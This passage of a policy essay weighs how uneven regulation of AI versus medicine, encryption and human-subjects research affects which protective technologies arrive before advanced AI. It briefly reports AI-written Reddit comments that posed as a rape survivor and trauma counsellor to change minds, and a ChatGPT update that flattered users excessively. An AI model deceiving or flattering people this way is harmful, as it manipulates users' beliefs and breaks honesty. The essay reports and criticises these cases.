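Emulation could arrive before AI only if AI takes much longer. Based on Erdil's median, there is about a one-in-three chance that AI will still not have arrived by 2048. Shortening review by two years would raise emulation's chance of arriving first by about three percentage points, and a large increase in funding would probably raise it more.

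### What a long halt to AI would change

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human enhancement can't win a race against AI companies. They propose first shutting down frontier AI development everywhere, then giving enhanced researchers years or decades to work on alignment. This would restrict AI far more heavily than medicine is restricted now.

A halt makes medical review much more important. The table is based on Beren's 40-year programme and the assumption that AI arrives an average of 5 years after the halt ends.

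| Length of halt | Enhancement arrives before AI (40 years) | With five years less review (35 years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| 20 years | 2% | 5% |
| 30 years | 14% | 37% |
| 35 years | 37% | 100% |

Saving five years makes no practical difference without a halt, but adds 23 percentage points with a 30-year halt. These figures are probably too favourable to enhancement, because computers would keep improving during the halt unless governments restricted them too. McAleese warns that cheap, powerful hardware would let more groups build advanced AI, so it could arrive much less than five years after a long halt ended. Some developers might also break the rules.

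A halt to frontier AI would have to last about 25 years for children selected today, or at least 40 for Beren's larger programme. Each year saved by lighter review would take a year off the halt governments had to enforce, but it would also leave less time to find out whether the first edited children were healthy before clinics made more.

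## Defensive technologies and safety research competing with frontier AI

Some technologies aim to limit the harm AI could do without replacing it. Vaccines could protect people against a virus designed with AI's help, studies of users could show how chatbots influence people, and new encryption could replace systems that AI learns to break. Such a technology is *safety-promoting* if its earlier arrival would lower the risk from AI. Supporters of a technology sometimes assume too easily that it meets this condition. Several of these technologies need approvals that an AI company does not. If those approvals are delaying them, uneven oversight is making AI more dangerous than it has to be.

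### Changing the order of arrival

The idea of differential technology development began with doubts about bans. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least while the world has many independent governments. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do little harm, but it could fail completely against a self-replicating machine, because a single violation might be fatal.

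Governments and funders can influence how fast each technology develops, and so which comes first. Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom also thought superintelligence was worth having early, because it could help with other dangers and people would have to face it at some point anyway.

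Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues gave a fuller version of the proposal in *Differential technology development* (2022). A *safety technology* changes the risky technology itself, as alignment research tries to do with AI. A *defensive technology* limits the damage without changing the risky technology, as a vaccine does. A *substitute* offers much the same benefit at less risk, as solar power does for coal. The strategy works only if somebody can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and the paper concluded that both are sometimes possible. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) kept the proposal under a new name.

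Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, mainly favours speeding up defensive technologies. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) reports progress on open-source vaccines, healthier indoor air and Community Notes, the system that lets users of X attach corrections to posts. This approach appeals to people who distrust concentrated power because it doesn't require governments to decide whom to stop. But society repaired the ozone layer only after years of visible damage, and a danger that is catastrophic the first time it appears would not allow such a late response.

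In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could sort technologies this way. He argued, in a passage Clancy quotes, that helpful and dangerous techniques are too closely mixed for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". Governments had kept secret military science apart from open science for perhaps five years at a time. Von Neumann expected any division between useful and harmful subjects to dissolve within ten years, and thought a ban would have to be enforced everywhere.

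Clancy replies that a few years may be enough. If AI that transforms society is close, getting a defence several years earlier could be very valuable, and von Neumann seems to have thought a lead of that length was possible. This reply is most convincing for defences that can be completed, such as replacing an encryption standard, and less so where attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

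### Vaccines and germ-killing light

Biological weapons have been hard to make largely because the laboratory work is difficult, and AI could teach some of it. Clancy cites a 2023 paper in which language models acted as tutors for building a bioweapon, though critics pointed out that the paper didn't compare the models with an ordinary web search. Clancy also reports a tournament in which forecasters estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2050. The median estimate was 8% among experts and 1.5% among generalists with good forecasting records.

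A new vaccine needs an ethics committee's approval and the FDA's permission before the first American volunteer receives it. It then usually goes through three stages of trials, and the company needs a licence covering both the product and the factory. The process often takes ten years or more.

Official review can be a small part of that time, as it was for COVID-19 vaccines. Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and the first American volunteer received a vaccine on 16 March. Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November and got it on 11 December. The FDA's final review therefore took 21 of the 335 days between the sequence's release and authorisation, or about 6%. Much of the rest went on a trial of about 44,000 people, which would have been needed even without official review to find out whether the vaccine worked.

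Ethics rules may have caused more delay than the FDA did. Some scientists wanted *challenge trials*, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, because these need far fewer people and don't have to wait for natural infections. Britain approved the first COVID-19 challenge study only in February 2021, when vaccines were already in use. Researchers would still have needed time to find a safe dose of the virus, so it is unclear how much sooner they would have had an answer.

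Money was probably the larger constraint. The American government committed more than $10 billion to Covid-19 vaccines, which let companies expand production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. A vaccine against a virus that nobody has released has hardly any customers except governments, which can withdraw their funding. In August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, even though mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to redesign.

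Germ-killing ultraviolet light works against airborne viruses that nobody has identified yet. Older lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers put them near the ceiling or inside air ducts. *Far-UVC* lamps use a shorter wavelength, about 222 nanometres, which barely gets past the dead outer layer of the skin, so they can shine into an occupied room. In a 2022 test, British and American researchers used them to cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by more than 90%.

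Far-UVC lamps face little review in the United States. A company can sell one to clean the air in offices without prior approval, though it has to register its factory and avoid false claims because the Environmental Protection Agency treats the lamp as a "pesticide device". A lamp sold for medical use normally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. Exposure limits may matter more, because they determine how bright a lamp can be. In 2022, the American body that recommends workplace limits raised its eight-hour eye exposure limit about sevenfold at the wavelength these lamps emit.

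Weak demand holds back germicidal ultraviolet light more than regulation does. Building owners pay for the lamps, but the benefit goes to the people who avoid infection there and to those they would otherwise have infected. The evidence that the lamps prevent disease is also thin, so better trials would increase sales more than looser regulation would. A trial in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, found about 9% fewer respiratory infections when the lamps were on, a difference that could be due to chance. Far-UVC lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs.

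### University studies and company experiments

Universities and AI companies both experiment on people who use AI, but under different rules. American federal rules require ethics review of federally funded research on people, and many universities also require it for their other studies. The rules define research as work designed to produce generalizable knowledge, so a company that compares two versions of a chatbot to improve its product usually needs no outside approval.

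Facebook's experiment on moods made this difference famous. For one week in 2012, the company hid some cheerful posts from one group of users and some gloomy posts from another. The first group's own posts then became very slightly gloomier, and the second group's very slightly more cheerful. Facebook had not asked any of the 689,003 people in the experiment for specific consent. Two of the three authors had worked on the study at Cornell University, which decided that its ethics board didn't need to review it because Facebook had run the experiment and collected the data. After the results came out in 2014, the journal published an expression of concern.

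Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In some comments the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor, and in others it used guesses about a person's age, sex and politics based on their earlier posts. According to the draft results, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as comments written by humans.

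A Zurich ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI. The advice wasn't binding, and the study went ahead. After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the university issued a formal warning, and public anger led the researchers to decide against publishing the results.

That same week, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Small tests had suggested that people liked the new version, but the company began withdrawing it three days later. Neither the tests nor the release needed an ethics committee's approval, although the update reached far more people than the Reddit comments did.

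A lack of data probably holds university research back more than ethics review does, although the difference in review burden is large. Many low-risk studies of consenting adults qualify for an exemption from full review, and others typically wait weeks or a few months. In 2025 MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial of chatbot use with 981 volunteers, and OpenAI could also analyse millions of real conversations. Outside researchers need OpenAI's permission to do the same, however quickly their ethics board approves a study.

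Review matters more for experiments in which asking for consent would spoil the result. A company can run these and keep the results private. But researchers can sometimes find an alternative. OpenAI had studied persuasion using posts from the same Reddit forum, but its models wrote replies in private and the company showed them to testers. This deceives nobody on the forum, but it is a weaker experiment because testers may react differently from people defending their own opinions.

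### Cryptography in December 2026

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly with today's computers. *Post-quantum cryptography* relies on different problems, chosen to withstand future quantum computers. NIST, the American standards agency, published the first finished standards for it in August 2024, about eight years after asking for proposals.

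During 2026, AI companies made unexpectedly fast progress against older encryption systems. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) about this progress. They had not broken encryption but believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency wanted further research limited to a small team coordinating with it.

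On 2 December the government issued two public warnings that didn't quite match. Three agencies jointly said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The warnings could both be right, because an attack that needs enormous computing power endangers few people today, but a spy agency can store encrypted messages now and read them once the attack requires less computing power. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

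Anthropic and OpenAI responded on 5 December with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) confirming that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and both companies moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. They did not announce a pause. On 7 December, *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the agency was considering such limits.

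The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, who had argued in *Fortune* that week against slowing legitimate research. Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but thinks adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway, because knowledge may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers also trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it, so banning such attempts would weaken their main test.

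Intelligence officials worried instead, VandeHei reports, that China could steal the work, in which case American research would help the adversary it was meant to stay ahead of. Suppose an adversary working alone would take five years on average to find a usable attack, with the same chance of success each year. Suppose also that replacing the old encryption takes five years from the first warning. The replacement then has a 37% chance of being finished before the adversary finds an attack. A pause that delayed the warning by a year would cut this chance to 30%. Theft would cut it as much if it shortened the adversary's average time from five years to a little over four.

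The case for a narrow pause is stronger now that the warning is public, because a better attack on the old systems would add little to the reasons for replacing them and would be worth stealing. But defenders would still like to know which systems to replace first, and the companies have not said. Research into the new standards is much harder to give up, because everyone is about to depend on them, and a pause covering all cryptography would leave them less tested.

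The switch to new encryption is slow mainly for practical reasons. An organisation has to find every place where it uses the old encryption, including equipment that is hard to update, and until recently few had an urgent reason to pay for this. Review adds some delay for companies that sell encryption products to the American government, because they need a certificate that has often taken more than a year to obtain.

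### What would speed up the protective side

Four remedies could help, though their value varies between technologies.

| Remedy | Vaccines | Far-UVC light | University studies | New encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster review | Useful before an emergency | Little to shorten in the US | Saves weeks or months | Quicker certificates |
| More review of frontier AI | Buys time | Buys time | Could require companies to share data | May delay the discovery of flaws |
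| Common standards by risk | Little effect | Agreed exposure limits | Same ethics rules for companies | Little effect |
| Public purchase | Large effect | Large effect | Grants for independent studies | Large buyers can insist on it |

Regulators can review products faster without lowering their standards. In the device studies, approvals came about six months sooner after the FDA had published what it expected. Officials could similarly agree on trial designs for pandemic vaccines before the next pandemic. They could also approve the common parts of a vaccine once and ask for new evidence only on the part that changes. Regulators already handle flu vaccines much like this, letting manufacturers update the strains without repeating the large trials.

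More review of frontier AI would give defences of every kind more time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that expands a technology it can't later withdraw. The company learns about the dangers partly by expanding and partly by waiting. It tends to expand too fast because it bears less of the harm than society does, or keeps more of the gains. The regulator knows less about the technology than the company does.

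In a model with one regulator and one company, the policy with the best worst-case result is provably a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The company can always go slower, and because it is keener to expand than society is, society also benefits when it does. The same result holds if waiting gives others time to develop vaccines or safety methods. But the model doesn't cover what happens if a competitor abroad ignores the cap.

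Delay also postpones any protection that AI could provide. McAleese guessed that one more year of safety research would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point, while a year's exposure to natural dangers such as asteroids adds about 0.0001 points. Engineered pandemics are a greater danger during a delay. The philosopher Toby Ord put their risk of causing an existential catastrophe at about one in 30 over a century, or roughly 0.03 points a year. Delay is worthwhile on these figures, but that conclusion depends almost entirely on McAleese's guess about the benefit of safety research.

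Some of this review already happens in private. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This narrows the gap in oversight between AI and medicine, but because the reviews are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are delaying dangerous uses or protective ones.

Common standards would base review on how dangerous the research is instead of which institution does it. Clancy notes that companies drive AI research, while academic scientists still make most of the fundamental advances in biology. Rules written for universities therefore don't cover much AI research. Under a common standard, an experiment on people's moods would need the same ethics check at Facebook as at Cornell. Companies run huge numbers of trivial tests, such as comparing button colours, so the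 rule would need a threshold to exclude them. If the rule covered only experiments, a company could avoid it by releasing a change to everyone without testing it first, which would be worse.

Public purchasing is the most direct answer to missing demand. The German solar subsidies worked this way, by giving manufacturers a market to grow into. In 2004 the United States set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and other attacks. The first big contract, $877.5 million for an anthrax vaccine, attracted a supplier but could not solve a technical problem with the vaccine. The FDA put a trial on hold because it doubted the vaccine was stable enough, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006.

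Purchasing rules work better when the product already exists. The NSA requires most new equipment for national security systems to support post-quantum encryption from January 2027, which gives suppliers a reason to build it in for other customers too.

### Objections to favouring protective tools

People may accept a protective tool only because someone independent has checked it. In July 2022, for example, NIST advanced SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum encryption, to a further round of its competition. Within weeks, two researchers in Belgium had broken it with about an hour of computation on a single processor core. If NIST had approved SIKE early to save time, organisations might have replaced their old encryption with something far weaker.

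In 1976 the American government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, and officials stopped the programme. A trial of ordinary size would almost certainly have missed such a rare effect, but monitoring after approval caught it. A longer wait before approval is therefore not always the best way to earn trust.

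Safety research can also make AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked mainly on safety, published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. The method made models better at doing what users wanted and later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Bostrom treated work as neutral if it advances attack and defence equally, unless "countries we identify as responsible" do it. Any government could claim that exception for itself. A regulator could limit the problem by easing the rules only for specific tasks, such as testing whether a model can help make a weapon, rather than for everything a safety team does.

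Developers will also call their own products protective if that gets them lighter rules or more money. Start-ups already have some reason to do so. For example, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, mentioned a programme for founders of defensive technology companies when it introduced its interview with Buterin. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their search for cryptographic weaknesses as a way to give defenders time. This is plausible, but both companies also profit from the models they use for the search.

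The label on an ultraviolet lamp can be weak evidence that the lamp works, because the EPA bans false claims about these lamps but does not routinely check whether they work before they go on sale. A public buyer could instead pay for results, such as fewer infections in schools with lamps than in similar schools without them. AI safety research is harder to buy this way because nobody can measure how much a project has lowered the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.
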